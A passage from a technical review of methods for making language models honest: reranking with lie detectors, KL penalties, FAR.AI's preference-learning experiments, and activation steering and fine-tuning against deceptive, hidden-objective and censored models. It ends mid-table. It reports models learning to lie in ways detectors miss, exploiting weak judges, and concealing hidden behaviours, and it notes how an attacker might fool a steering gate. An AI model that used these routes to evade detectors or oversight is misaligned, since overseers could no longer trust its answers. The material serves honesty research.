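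### Keeping the best of n samples

Reranking has no explicit penalty, but it cannot move far from the base model either. To see why, give each reply a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's replies that score lower. For a single random reply, every value of u is equally likely. The best of n replies has a density of n · u^(n−1), so its KL divergence from the base model is

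∫ n · u^(n−1) · ln( n · u^(n−1) ) du = ln n − (n−1)/n

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This gives 1.40 nats for n = 10, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

The calculation assumes that no two samples tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. If a model has only two possible replies, both equally likely, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples we draw.

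So reranking usually does little harm to fluency. As with PPLM, its success depends on the base model and the classifier. Suppose a detector passes 90% of honest answers and 10% of lies, and we draw answers until one passes.

| Honest share of the base model's answers | Chance that ten samples include an honest one | Chance that the first accepted answer is honest | Average number of samples needed |
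| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99.9% | 90% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 65% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 10% | 8% | 9.3 |

At a base rate of 10%, an average batch of 100 answers contains 10 honest ones, of which 9 pass, and 90 lies, of which 9 also pass. Half of the accepted answers are therefore lies. At a base rate of 1%, lies that pass outnumber honest answers that pass by 11 to 1.

The detector multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.9/0.1 = 9, however many draws are allowed. For 90% of accepted answers to be honest, the factor must be 81 if 10% of answers are honest before filtering, and 891 if 1% are. A detector that still passes 90% of honest answers could then pass only about 1.1% of lies in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

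Choosing the highest-scoring of ten samples, instead of the first to pass a threshold, makes better use of a detector with finely graded scores. But if the detector consistently gives one type of lie a very high honesty score, drawing more samples makes it more likely that such a lie appears and is chosen.

Reranking can therefore suppress lying when a model lies on a prompt only some of the time and the detector lets few lies through. It cannot do much when the model lies on a prompt almost every time, which we would expect if the prompt gives it a strong reason to lie. The detector is then more useful for withholding the answer than for finding a better one. If only 1% of the model's answers were honest, the detector would reject all ten samples 32% of the time, and the system could decline to answer.

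### Tests of reranking

An early large test of reranking was *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which used a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and cite what it found. The researchers first trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons in which people judged pairs of answers for accuracy, coherence and usefulness. The largest WebGPT model wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward.

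Human judges preferred these answers to the same model's single answers 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning against the same reward model, with a KL penalty, only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods offered little benefit over reranking alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that sampling 64 times lets the model visit many more websites and that reinforcement learning makes its answers less varied.

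On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's reranked answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, both higher than GPT-3's results. Refusals can explain little of the gain, since WebGPT almost always tried to answer, while GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions when given a prompt that encouraged caution. However, the comparison did not include WebGPT without reranking, so it can't separate the effect of reranking from that of web access. The reward model also measured what people found convincing, and Nakano and colleagues warn that this encourages a model to cherry-pick its references, which would mislead readers through a selective use of true information.

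Later work replaced human preferences with probes. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a probe to find signs of sycophancy inside a reward model and lowered the reward accordingly. Optimising for the corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to detect and help correct hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B. One probe marks factual claims as the model writes, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, a separate prompt asks the model to maintain, retract or correct it. Further probes score the proposed retractions and corrections, so the system can sample many and keep the one that scores best.

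Reranking Gemma's revisions with probes worked better than letting Gemma grade them itself, and with 256 samples per claim, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations apparently contained information about the quality of its revisions that was missing from its written grades. This is encouraging for lie detection, which also has to find something the model does not write down.

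The complete system, which combined training against the probes with reranking of 32 samples, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Without reranking, the reduction was only slightly smaller. The largest part of the full reduction, 35 percentage points, came from inserting the revisions into the text while the model was still writing, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful. Reranking also could not help with the 44% of hallucinations that the first two probes missed.

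Prasad and colleagues measured hallucination rather than lying. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the claims using web search, so the probes learned to predict whether a claim was true, and a false claim counted as a failure even if Gemma believed it.

### FAR.AI's experiments with a lie detector in training

Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI studied lying more directly in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They simulated a developer who trains a model on the preferences of low-cost labellers, who prefer a lie to the truth unless someone points out the lie. A lie detector therefore screens the answers, and a more expensive reviewer checks the ones it flags.

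DolusChat, the dataset built for this experiment, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the model is an assistant inside an app that has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background facts, so the experiment does not cover deception by omission.

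The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5% of the examples. On the rest of the dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.993. It caught about 68% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at 1%. Cundy and Gleave varied the detection threshold to see how the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches, affected training.

The researchers gave a truthful answer a score of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1, and used these scores to simulate preferences. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's own summary, reports that the simulated labellers chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. The researchers did not use the detector in training after this labelling step.

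Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama on the preferences with two algorithms:

- Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. It is off-policy, which means that the model learns from existing answers and does not write its own during training.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is on-policy. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on the preferences scores them, and the update makes the better ones more likely. A KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, here a copy of Llama fine-tuned on the preferred answers.

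GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers to new prompts, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

With GRPO, a small difference in the detector could make the trained model dishonest instead of honest. In one run, with a detector that caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers. In another, with a detector that caught 57%, it lied in 93%. According to FAR.AI's summary, models lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught 60–70% of lies, and less than 25% of the time when it caught more than 80%.

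DPO was much safer with weak detectors. In one run with a detector that caught 82% of lies, the model lied in 15% of its answers. The lying rate under DPO rose gradually as the detector got worse and never exceeded 65%.

A stronger KL penalty also made models trained with GRPO more honest. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the KL coefficient from 0 to 0.5 reduced the lying rate from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies, and it made no significant difference under DPO.

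After GRPO training with the weaker of these two detectors and a weak KL penalty, most of the model's answers were lies that the detector missed.

DPO and GRPO produced different results even though both learned from the same preferences. With a detector that catches 65% of lies, the labellers choose the truthful answer in about two thirds of the pairs. A model that learned only this overall preference should become fairly honest, which is roughly what happened with DPO. GRPO gives the model direct feedback on many of its own answers, so the model can find the minority of lies that the labellers reward.

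The experiment is weaker evidence for the detector than it might seem. Half of the answers in DolusChat are lies, so a detector that caught 80% of them, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would send about 48,600 of 120,000 answers to the expensive reviewer. Training the detector takes about 6,000 additional expensive labels, which brings the total to about 54,600 checks. Cundy and Gleave calculate that checking that many answers at random would also have made lying unprofitable on average. They expect the detector to have a clear advantage when lies are rarer, because random checks would then mostly land on honest answers.

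### Why the penalty matters

Cundy and Gleave's scores reward an undetected lie more than the truth, so training does not remove the incentive to lie. The formula for p* shows how the penalty can hold this incentive in check. Suppose the reference model tells the truth 90% of the time, and the detector catches 7 of the 10 lies in every 100 answers. With the scores 1, 2 and −1, the share of lies under p* is:

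| KL coefficient λ | Share of lies at the optimum |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 10% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

At λ = 0.5, an undetected lie gains a factor of e² over the truth, which is not enough to overcome the model's initial preference for honesty. At λ = 0.1, it gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. These coefficients don't correspond exactly to those in the experiment, where GRPO rescaled the rewards and the reward model only approximated the scores. But the model in the experiment also stayed mostly honest under a strong penalty and lied nearly all the time under a weak one.

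No coefficient does much better than 8%. In this ideal case, a strong penalty mostly preserves the reference model's existing honesty, and training adds little to it.

The calculation does not explain why sensitive detectors worked so well. With a detector that caught 95% of lies and the experiment's default λ of 0.1, the optimal policy would still lie 99% of the time, but the trained model lied only 8% of the time. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn that the labellers preferred them. Consistent with this, a more accurate reward model led to more lying at a given true positive rate.

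This makes the result less reassuring for larger models. If honesty depends on the reward model failing to learn something, a reward model that learns from fewer examples would need a better detector. But larger language models also allow better detectors. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.981 for a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Cundy and Gleave do not know which effect would be stronger. In their experiments with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, size had no clear effect on lying.

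"Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion" recommends using detectors that catch over 90% of lies, off-policy training, a strong KL penalty to keep the model close to a trusted honest one, and a separate monitor that isn't used in training. Such accurate detectors are hard to get outside a dataset like DolusChat, where the detector's training and test examples come from the same source. On Liars' Bench, even the best detector for Llama caught only about half of the lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Strong penalties may also be impractical, because developers of frontier reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller ones.

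### Other evidence on KL penalties

Later experiments led to different conclusions about how much a KL penalty helps, partly because they tested it against different failures. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found a clear benefit when they trained Qwen3 models to make fewer factual errors. An answer received a reward of 1 if another model found no conflict with documents from the web, and 0 otherwise. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, training could produce short, uninformative answers with few claims that could be wrong. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 kept the answers informative while still reducing errors.

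The formula for p* suggests why. When the coefficient is very small, p* is close to the base model restricted to answers with a reward of 1. Long answers have more chances to contain a mistake, so most of the answers that remain are short. A stronger penalty keeps p* closer to the base model, which tends to write detailed answers.

With a suitable penalty, Qwen3-8B's share of wrong answers to short factual questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because the model learned to say it did not know. On one set of questions, it declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%.

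This makes the model more factually reliable, but some of those refusals may have been dishonest. The model also gets a reward of 1 if it claims not to know something it knows, as in the knowledge reports in Liars' Bench. Chen and colleagues found that the model answered slightly fewer questions correctly when it could decline, although it had lost no accuracy when it had to guess. So it probably declined some questions it could have answered.

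*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a KL penalty did not help. It trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a fairly weak judge model, using coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the trained models exploited the weak judge's flaws to a similar degree at every setting. This does not necessarily contradict FAR.AI's results, since FAR.AI's models also lied around 90% of the time when the coefficient was below 0.05. But coefficients from different experiments are hard to compare because the rewards are on different scales.

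More fundamentally, a KL penalty may not help because it controls how far a model moves from its base but not in which direction, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) makes a similar point about training models to stay faithful to source documents, where copying was a shortcut to a high reward. Under the formula for p*, the probability of the highest-reward texts grows most, whatever the coefficient, so a stronger penalty reduces both the shortcut and the intended improvement. If a lie detector gives some lies the highest honesty scores, a KL penalty can limit how much the model learns to favour them, but only a better detector can reverse the preference.

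None of these three 2026 papers measured lying, so FAR.AI's experiments remain the most relevant evidence on what a KL penalty does to honesty.

### When the base model lies

A KL penalty pulls a model toward its base whether or not the base is honest. In FAR.AI's experiments this mostly helped, because Llama's developers had already trained it to be honest. But the original model still lied in 22% of its answers to DolusChat prompts, often when it was told that someone was forcing it to lie or when the lie was harmless. The fine-tuned copy that served as the reference model did not lie at a substantial rate.

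Suppose instead that the reference model lies 90% of the time and the detector still catches 70% of its lies. With the same scores as before, the optimal model at λ = 0.5 lies 95% of the time, and no value of λ brings the rate below 87%. The rate stays high because a weak penalty lets training increase the undetected lies that earn reward, while a strong penalty keeps the model close to a reference that already lies often.

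The KL penalty can favour lying even when the reference model has a low average lying rate, because it compares the trained model with the reference on each prompt separately. A reference model might be honest in ordinary conversation but lie almost every time its operator has something to hide. On those prompts, the penalty would favour lying. Developers could use a more honest model as the reference, but they would first have to check its honesty in the same situations.

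## Honesty steering in Llama-3.3-70B: fixed and selective changes to activations

Steering a model's activations takes few samples and no further training. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used it in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make LLaMA-7B and two chat models built on it more truthful. They trained a probe on each attention head (a part of a layer that looks up information about earlier tokens) to tell true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while only about a third of the model's own answers were true. At every token, the method shifts the outputs of the heads with the best probes by α standard deviations in the direction from the average false answer to the average true one. In Alpaca, one of the chat models, this raised the benchmark's combined score for true and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. But as α grew, the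 combined score rose and then fell, and the model answered more questions with "I have no comment". In Vicuna, the other chat model, steering raised the share of true answers to 88.6%, but the combined score only to 74.0%.

TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) instead tests steering on models whose system prompts tell them to deceive. Its main model is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. The July 2026 revision of the paper, first published in April, added training scenarios and tests on several other kinds of dishonesty.

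### From 50 scenarios to a direction and a boundary

The July version uses 50 self-report scenarios, in which the model has something to disclose. Each scenario pairs one user prompt with two system prompts, one asking for honesty and one for deception. Llama writes a reply under each, and the researchers average its activations at one layer over the reply's tokens. This gives 50 honest and 50 dishonest points.

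A logistic regression then learns to separate the two groups. It estimates the probability that an activation h is honest as sigmoid(w · h + b), where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Dividing w by its length gives the honesty direction v, and ρ = h · v is the position of an activation along that direction. The estimate is exactly 0.5 at

m = −b / ‖w‖

which is the decision boundary. Activations with ρ below m are on the dishonest side. A steering vector computed by subtracting averages points in nearly the same direction in Llama, but it doesn't come with a boundary.

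Let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the average positions of the honest and dishonest replies, and σ⁺ the standard deviation of the honest ones. Herbster and colleagues compare three ways of changing the activations at the chosen layer:

- Fixed addition changes every token by the same amount: h′ = h + α(μ⁺ − μ⁻) · v.
- The target method moves tokens on the dishonest side to a set position s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺, so that h′ = h + (s − ρ) · v if ρ < m. It leaves other tokens alone.
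- The mirror method moves tokens on the dishonest side across the boundary, by an amount that depends on how far they are from it: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ) · v if ρ < m. It also leaves other tokens alone.

The table illustrates the differences by showing where three tokens end up at strengths from the experiments. It assumes that the boundary is at 0, the average honest reply is at 1, the average dishonest reply is at −1, and σ⁺ is 0.1.

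| Position before steering | Fixed, α = 4 | Target, α = 24 | Mirror, α = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 7.9 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 7 | 3.4 | 7 |

At α = 1, the mirror method would move the token at −1 to its mirror image at 1. At α = 4, it overshoots to 7, as far as fixed addition does. So the selective methods do not always make smaller changes to the tokens they move. They do less damage mainly because they skip tokens that are already on the honest side, and the mirror method also barely moves those near the boundary.

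### A gate instead of small steps

PPLM applies the same limits on steering, such as short steps and stopping early after 20 tokens, whether or not the text already has the attribute. The target and mirror methods instead use a gate that turns steering on or off for each token. They have no KL penalty, so only the gate and the choice of strength keep the text close to what the base model would write.

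Li and colleagues trace the idea of changing activations back to PPLM, and they point out that shifting an activation along a probe's direction is equivalent to taking one step along the probe's gradient. If a linear probe with weights w estimates the probability of honesty as p, the gradient is

∇ log p = (1 − p) · w

The raw gradient shrinks as the probe becomes more confident that the activation is honest. At p = 0.99 it is 50 times smaller than at the boundary, where p = 0.5. Following the raw gradient would therefore act as a soft gate. PPLM loses this benefit when it steers with a trained classifier, because all its steps are then the same length, and the gate restores the benefit in a cruder form.

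Herbster and colleagues steer the whole reply instead of stopping early, as PPLM does. Earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects a reply's first few tokens. Under a deceptive system prompt, Llama's activations also stayed far from the honest average throughout the reply, so a model steered for only 20 tokens might well go back to lying.

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that differed only in which tokens they steered, keeping the direction, the strength and the share of steered tokens constant. The targets were toxicity and emotion, not honesty. Steering the tokens furthest from the target behaviour changed the text more, and harmed fluency less, than the other simple selection rules did.

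Such a gate has no memory, so it can't distinguish a single stray token from a long drift away from the target. Eshraghi and colleagues therefore built a second gate that keeps a running average ē of recent shortfalls:

ē ← (1 − β) · ē + β · e

where e is how far the current token falls short of the desired position and β controls how quickly the gate forgets. With β = 0.2, one shortfall of 1 raises the average from 0 to 0.2, while five in a row raise it to 0.67. The gate steers more often when the average is high. It had the strongest effect when only a small share of tokens could be steered. A memory might also help with honesty, since a reply can become evasive gradually without any single token that looks clearly dishonest.

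### Honesty under an order to deceive

In the main test, a system prompt instructed Llama to deceive, and another language model rated its replies for honesty from 0 to 100. This judge had access to the truth and rated how fully each reply disclosed it, so either omitting or contradicting the truth lowered the score. The judge rated the replies' coherence separately.

Without steering, Llama scored about 23 under the deceptive system prompt and 93 under one that asked for honesty. Under the deceptive prompt, the target method raised the score to 77, fixed addition to 75 and the mirror method to 62. The target method closed about three quarters of the gap between the two prompts, and the mirror method closed a little over half. Coherence scores under steering were 87 to 89.

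These are the best results from a search over every layer and several steering strengths, counting only settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence Llama had with the honest prompt. The search appears to have used the same test prompts, so the scores may be slightly too high. The same settings also did best on two measurements that did not involve the judge: how close the steered replies were in meaning to Llama's honest ones, and how probable the steered text was according to unsteered Llama with an honest system prompt.

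The results also depended on which tokens the methods steered. Honesty scored 62 to 77 when Herbster and colleagues steered both the prompt and the reply, but only 38 to 42 when they steered the reply alone. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to deceive before Llama starts to write. If so, much of the effect may be similar to deleting that instruction. Adding a harmless instruction to the same prompt, such as an order to answer in French, would help show whether steering weakens only the order to deceive or the whole system prompt.

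### Coherent but less useful

The coherence judge assessed fluency, grammar, logical structure and relevance, but not whether steering made Llama worse at ordinary tasks. Herbster and colleagues therefore also used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions in which a language model compared each steered answer with one from unsteered Llama. A win rate of 0.5 means that steering did not make the answers worse overall.

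| Method | Honesty under the deceptive prompt | AlpacaEval win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed addition | 75 | about 0.09 |
| Target | 77 | about 0.09 |
| Mirror | 62 | 0.42 |

With fixed addition or the target method, the judge preferred the unsteered answer about nine times out of ten. A developer who left either method on permanently would accept this drop in quality on every ordinary request, including the many where the model had no reason to lie. The mirror method did much less damage but also restored less honesty.

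Fixed addition predictably does damage because it shifts every token a long way. The target method was meant to avoid this, but it failed because Llama's activations during ordinary tasks lie close to the honesty boundary or just below it. The gate treats these tokens as dishonest, and the target method then moves them all the way to s. In the earlier example, it moves a token at −0.1 by 3.5, while the mirror method moves it by only 0.8. The classifier learned the boundary only from honest and dishonest replies, so its training did not ensure that neutral text would fall on the honest side.

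The problem seems specific to honesty in Llama. In Qwen3.6-27B, the target method with the honesty direction changed accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU by at most about 0.6 percentage points. The target method also did little harm to Llama when the attribute was toxicity. With a system prompt that called for insults, it raised Llama's score for non-toxic language from 19.6 to 83.1, compared with 89.2 under a non-toxic prompt, and its AlpacaEval win rate stayed between 0.44 and 0.51 at every strength. Fixed addition raised the score to 85.0, but its win rate at that strength, measured at a nearby layer, was 0.06.

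Ordinary text is presumably well on the non-toxic side of a toxicity boundary, since few everyday answers resemble insults. We have less reason to expect a recipe or a piece of code to fall on the honest side of an honesty boundary, because it is neither a disclosure nor a concealment. Anyone who adapts a gate from detoxification to honesty should therefore check where neutral text falls before using the gate. Adding neutral text to the training data might fix the boundary, but Herbster and colleagues would prefer a method that doesn't require collecting it.

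Steering also made Llama repeat itself in long conversations. In the April version, a simulated user made a new false claim in each of five turns, and the system prompt told Llama to agree. All three methods brought honesty to about 70 by the end, while the unsteered model stayed below 8. Toward the end, about 35% of the sentences written under fixed addition closely resembled one from an earlier turn, a higher share than under the selective methods.

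The effect was larger when the researchers steered a dismissive Llama toward compassion for ten turns. The share of reused sentences was about 85% with fixed addition, 60% with the target method and 40% with the mirror method. It was about 45% for unsteered Llama with a compassionate prompt, so the mirror method added no repetition here. Coherence under fixed addition fell from 90 to 70 over the conversation, which a test with one reply per prompt would not have shown. In the July version, fixed addition again produced the most repetition.

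### Other kinds of dishonesty

Because the direction comes from replies to instructions, it might represent obedience to a particular instruction instead of honesty. The July version therefore applies the same vector in four other settings. The table shows three of them, and the fourth, AuditBench, follows the table because its results are reported as a range.

| Setting | Measure | Unsteered | Target | Mirror |
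| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MASK | Honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us | Games won by the crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| MASK, after harmful fine-tuning | Honesty score | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

With fixed addition, Llama scored 77.1% on MASK. All three methods also helped Qwen3.6-27B, raising its score from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%. The mirror method's result is the most convincing for Llama because the other two methods badly damaged its ordinary answers. MASK counts evasive answers as honest, so some of those two methods' gain could come from replies that no longer addressed the question.

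The training scenarios seem to have made a large difference. In April, the researchers used 90 scenarios, many of which asked Llama to assess evidence or correct a misconception. Steering raised the MASK score from 51.4% by only 7 to 14 points, compared with 22 to 28 points in July. Yet the April vector did better on that version's own test, raising honesty from 11 to between 84 and 88. A high score on prompts that resemble the training data is evidently a poor guide to how well a vector will transfer. Other teams have found weaker effects from honesty steering, and Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the quality of the training scenarios and the choice of layer.

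Among Us is a game in which a few impostors hide among a crew and have to lie to avoid being voted out. Copies of Llama played every role, and the researchers steered only the two impostors. The impostors' deception served a goal in the game and continued over many turns. With the target method, their win rate fell from 51% to 5%.

However, an impostor may also lose because steering has made it worse at the game. Herbster and colleagues left out fixed addition for this reason, but in Llama the target method harmed ordinary answers about as much. The mirror method's 80% is again better evidence that greater honesty caused the losses, as is the replication in Qwen3.6-27B, where the target method had hardly affected general ability and steering still raised the crewmates' win rate well above the baseline. The result also shows a drawback of honesty steering. Among Us allows lying, and a vector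 that stops harmful lies may stop harmless ones too.

AuditBench consists of models that have learned a hidden behaviour and will not admit to it when asked. An AI investigator questions each model and tries to identify the behaviour using its available tools. The investigator succeeded in 83% to 91% of cases when those tools included steering with the new honesty vector, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. With the benchmark's own honesty steering tool, it succeeded in 35% to 39%, so that tool did not help on these models.

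Using steering for audits avoids some of its practical problems. An auditor usually has access to the model's activations and time to tune the settings. It also matters less if steering makes the model worse at ordinary tasks, because no user depends on the answers. The auditor needs a lead that other tests can confirm.

The last setting was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, 40.7% of Llama's answers to general questions were misaligned, up from none, and its honesty score on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised the honesty score well above its original level but reduced misaligned answers only to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with the mirror method. Honesty steering is therefore at best a partial remedy for this kind of misalignment, since a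 model can become more honest on MASK and still give harmful answers.

In the AuditBench and emergent misalignment tests, the researchers computed the vector from the original Llama and applied it to versions that others had fine-tuned. The vector apparently still worked after this training. If that is generally true, developers could compute a vector while they still trust a model and use it to check later versions. Herbster and colleagues put the chance that vectors survive realistic amounts of fine-tuning at about 60%, and note that the changes in both tests may have been small compared with a full round of training.

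They are less confident (about 40%) that the method could run permanently without someone choosing the layer and boundary for each use. It also requires access to a model's activations, so it can't be used on closed models available only through an interface. A single direction may not cover every form of dishonesty, and other studies have found that steering can weaken resistance to jailbreaks. An attacker who knew the gate's boundary might also find prompts that keep the activations just on the honest side while the model deceives.

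### Spreading the change over several layers

When Herbster and colleagues steered one layer at a time, honesty peaked sharply near layer 26 of 80 in Llama and near layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover found only three to nine workable layers per model and a sharp loss of coherence beyond a certain steering strength.

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, tried spreading the change over many layers. They computed a separate honesty direction for each layer from pairs of prompts that told the model to act honestly or dishonestly. The strength at layer ℓ then follows a bell curve, also called a Gaussian:

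α_ℓ = A · exp( −(ℓ − c)² / (2w²) )

Here A is the maximum strength, c the central layer and w the width. If w is 4, a layer four steps from the centre gets 61% of the maximum strength, and a layer eight steps away gets 14%. The method has no gate, so every layer gets its share of steering whether or not the activations already look honest.

The table shows honesty scores on MASK for seven open-weight models. The researchers used a quarter of the benchmark to choose the best layer and strength for single-layer steering, and the best centre and width for the Gaussian.

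| Model | No steering | One layer | Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Spreading the change across layers with a Gaussian beat single-layer steering in six of the seven models, and it improved on the unsteered model in all seven. In two of the Qwen models, steering a single layer toward honesty made the model less honest, even with the layer and strength that had worked best on the tuning data. But Mistral did much better with a single layer, so spreading the change is not always best.

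Spreading steering across more layers could help simply because it adds more steering in total. Góral and colleagues therefore kept the total constant in two models and changed only how they divided it among the layers.

| Distribution over layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 20.8 | 27.0 |
| Even, in a band around the best single layer | 11.9 | 23.9 |
| Even, over all layers | 24.3 | 31.2 |
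| Random | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| Gaussian | 38.0 | 33.9 |

With the same total strength, the honesty score in Llama ranged from 11.9 to 38.0. The even band made both models less honest than they were without steering, although steering only its central layer had scored 33.3 in Llama. An honesty vector's strength therefore means little without the layers it was applied to.

Góral and colleagues attribute the Gaussian's success to its smoothness, which they say keeps the change from being concentrated in one place or diluted across the network. The random distribution fits this explanation poorly, because it isn't smooth and still beat the even band in both models. Part of the Gaussian's advantage may come from tuning. They fitted its centre and width to MASK data, while an even spread over all layers has nothing to fit once the total change is fixed. That total may also have suited the Gaussian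 better than the alternatives. The reported scores cover the whole benchmark, including the quarter used for tuning.

The paper reports results only on MASK, so it doesn't show whether steering many layers damages ordinary answers as fixed addition did in Llama-3.3-70B. It also compares the Gaussian with light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights to shift the activations toward the same honest examples. Fine-tuning scored 28.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 29.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, below the Gaussian's 38.0 and 33.9.

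## Dishonest and censored models: steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Herbster and colleagues mostly compared steered models with unsteered ones, but a developer also needs to know whether steering works better than changing the prompt or fine-tuning. In their main test, the honest and deceptive system prompts differed only in a closing instruction to either report Llama's failure truthfully or deflect. Changing that instruction brought the honesty score to 93, while the best steering method reached 77. So a developer who controls the system prompt should start by editing it. The case for steering is stronger when someone else controls the prompt or when the dishonesty comes from the model's weights.

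### Models trained to lie

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, compared methods across 32 model organisms and five test settings, three of which involved models that researchers had explicitly trained to lie. The best single method was fine-tuning on examples in which a prompt encourages deception but the model answers honestly. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, this raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%.

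The training examples were unrelated to the subjects the models were lying about, so the models can't have improved by learning the right answers. The deceptive prompts in the training data probably matter a great deal, because training can't correct dishonesty on a question the model already answers honestly.

Steering vectors did worse than prompting and fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues report that steering cut the dishonesty rate by 15% in the Anthropic study. If that figure applies to the average across settings, steering raised honesty from 27% to about 38%. By the same measure, fine-tuning cut dishonesty by 34%, and fine-tuning with prompts cut it by 52%, which still left about a third of the answers dishonest.

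Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to admit to hidden objectives. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes *Spilling the Beans*, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. The model then revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its hidden objectives in four tasks, compared with none before. The training only changed what the model admitted under questioning, but did not stop it from pursuing those objectives.

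### Models trained to censor

A model organism may have learned to state a falsehood by reflex, without believing otherwise, and Cooney and colleagues found this often hard to rule out. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studies Chinese open-weight models whose developers trained them to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. When asked about these subjects, Qwen3 models often state falsehoods but sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge they suppress. Their dishonesty also comes from a real developer's training, not from an experiment designed to produce it.

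The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune the methods and 90 to test them. They extracted more than 1,500 reference facts from answers by GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these subjects, and had Gemini 3 Flash check those facts. Gemini 3 Flash also rated each of the censored models' answers from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and noted whether the answer contradicted any of the facts.

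They compared these methods, among others:

- An honest system prompt told the model never to lie or withhold facts, or to act as a neutral encyclopedia.
- Few-shot prompting placed 16 general-knowledge questions, each with a correct answer from the same model, before the sensitive question.
- Plain continuation dropped the usual chat format. The model had to continue a document in which a "Chinese AI" dodges the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it.
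- Fine-tuning used data in the style of the Anthropic study, including honest answers to deceptive prompts and confessions to earlier deception.
- Steering added a fixed vector at one layer.
- Refusal removal erased from the weights a direction associated with refusing harmful requests.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: honesty score | Qwen3-32B: answers with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a falsehood |
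| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
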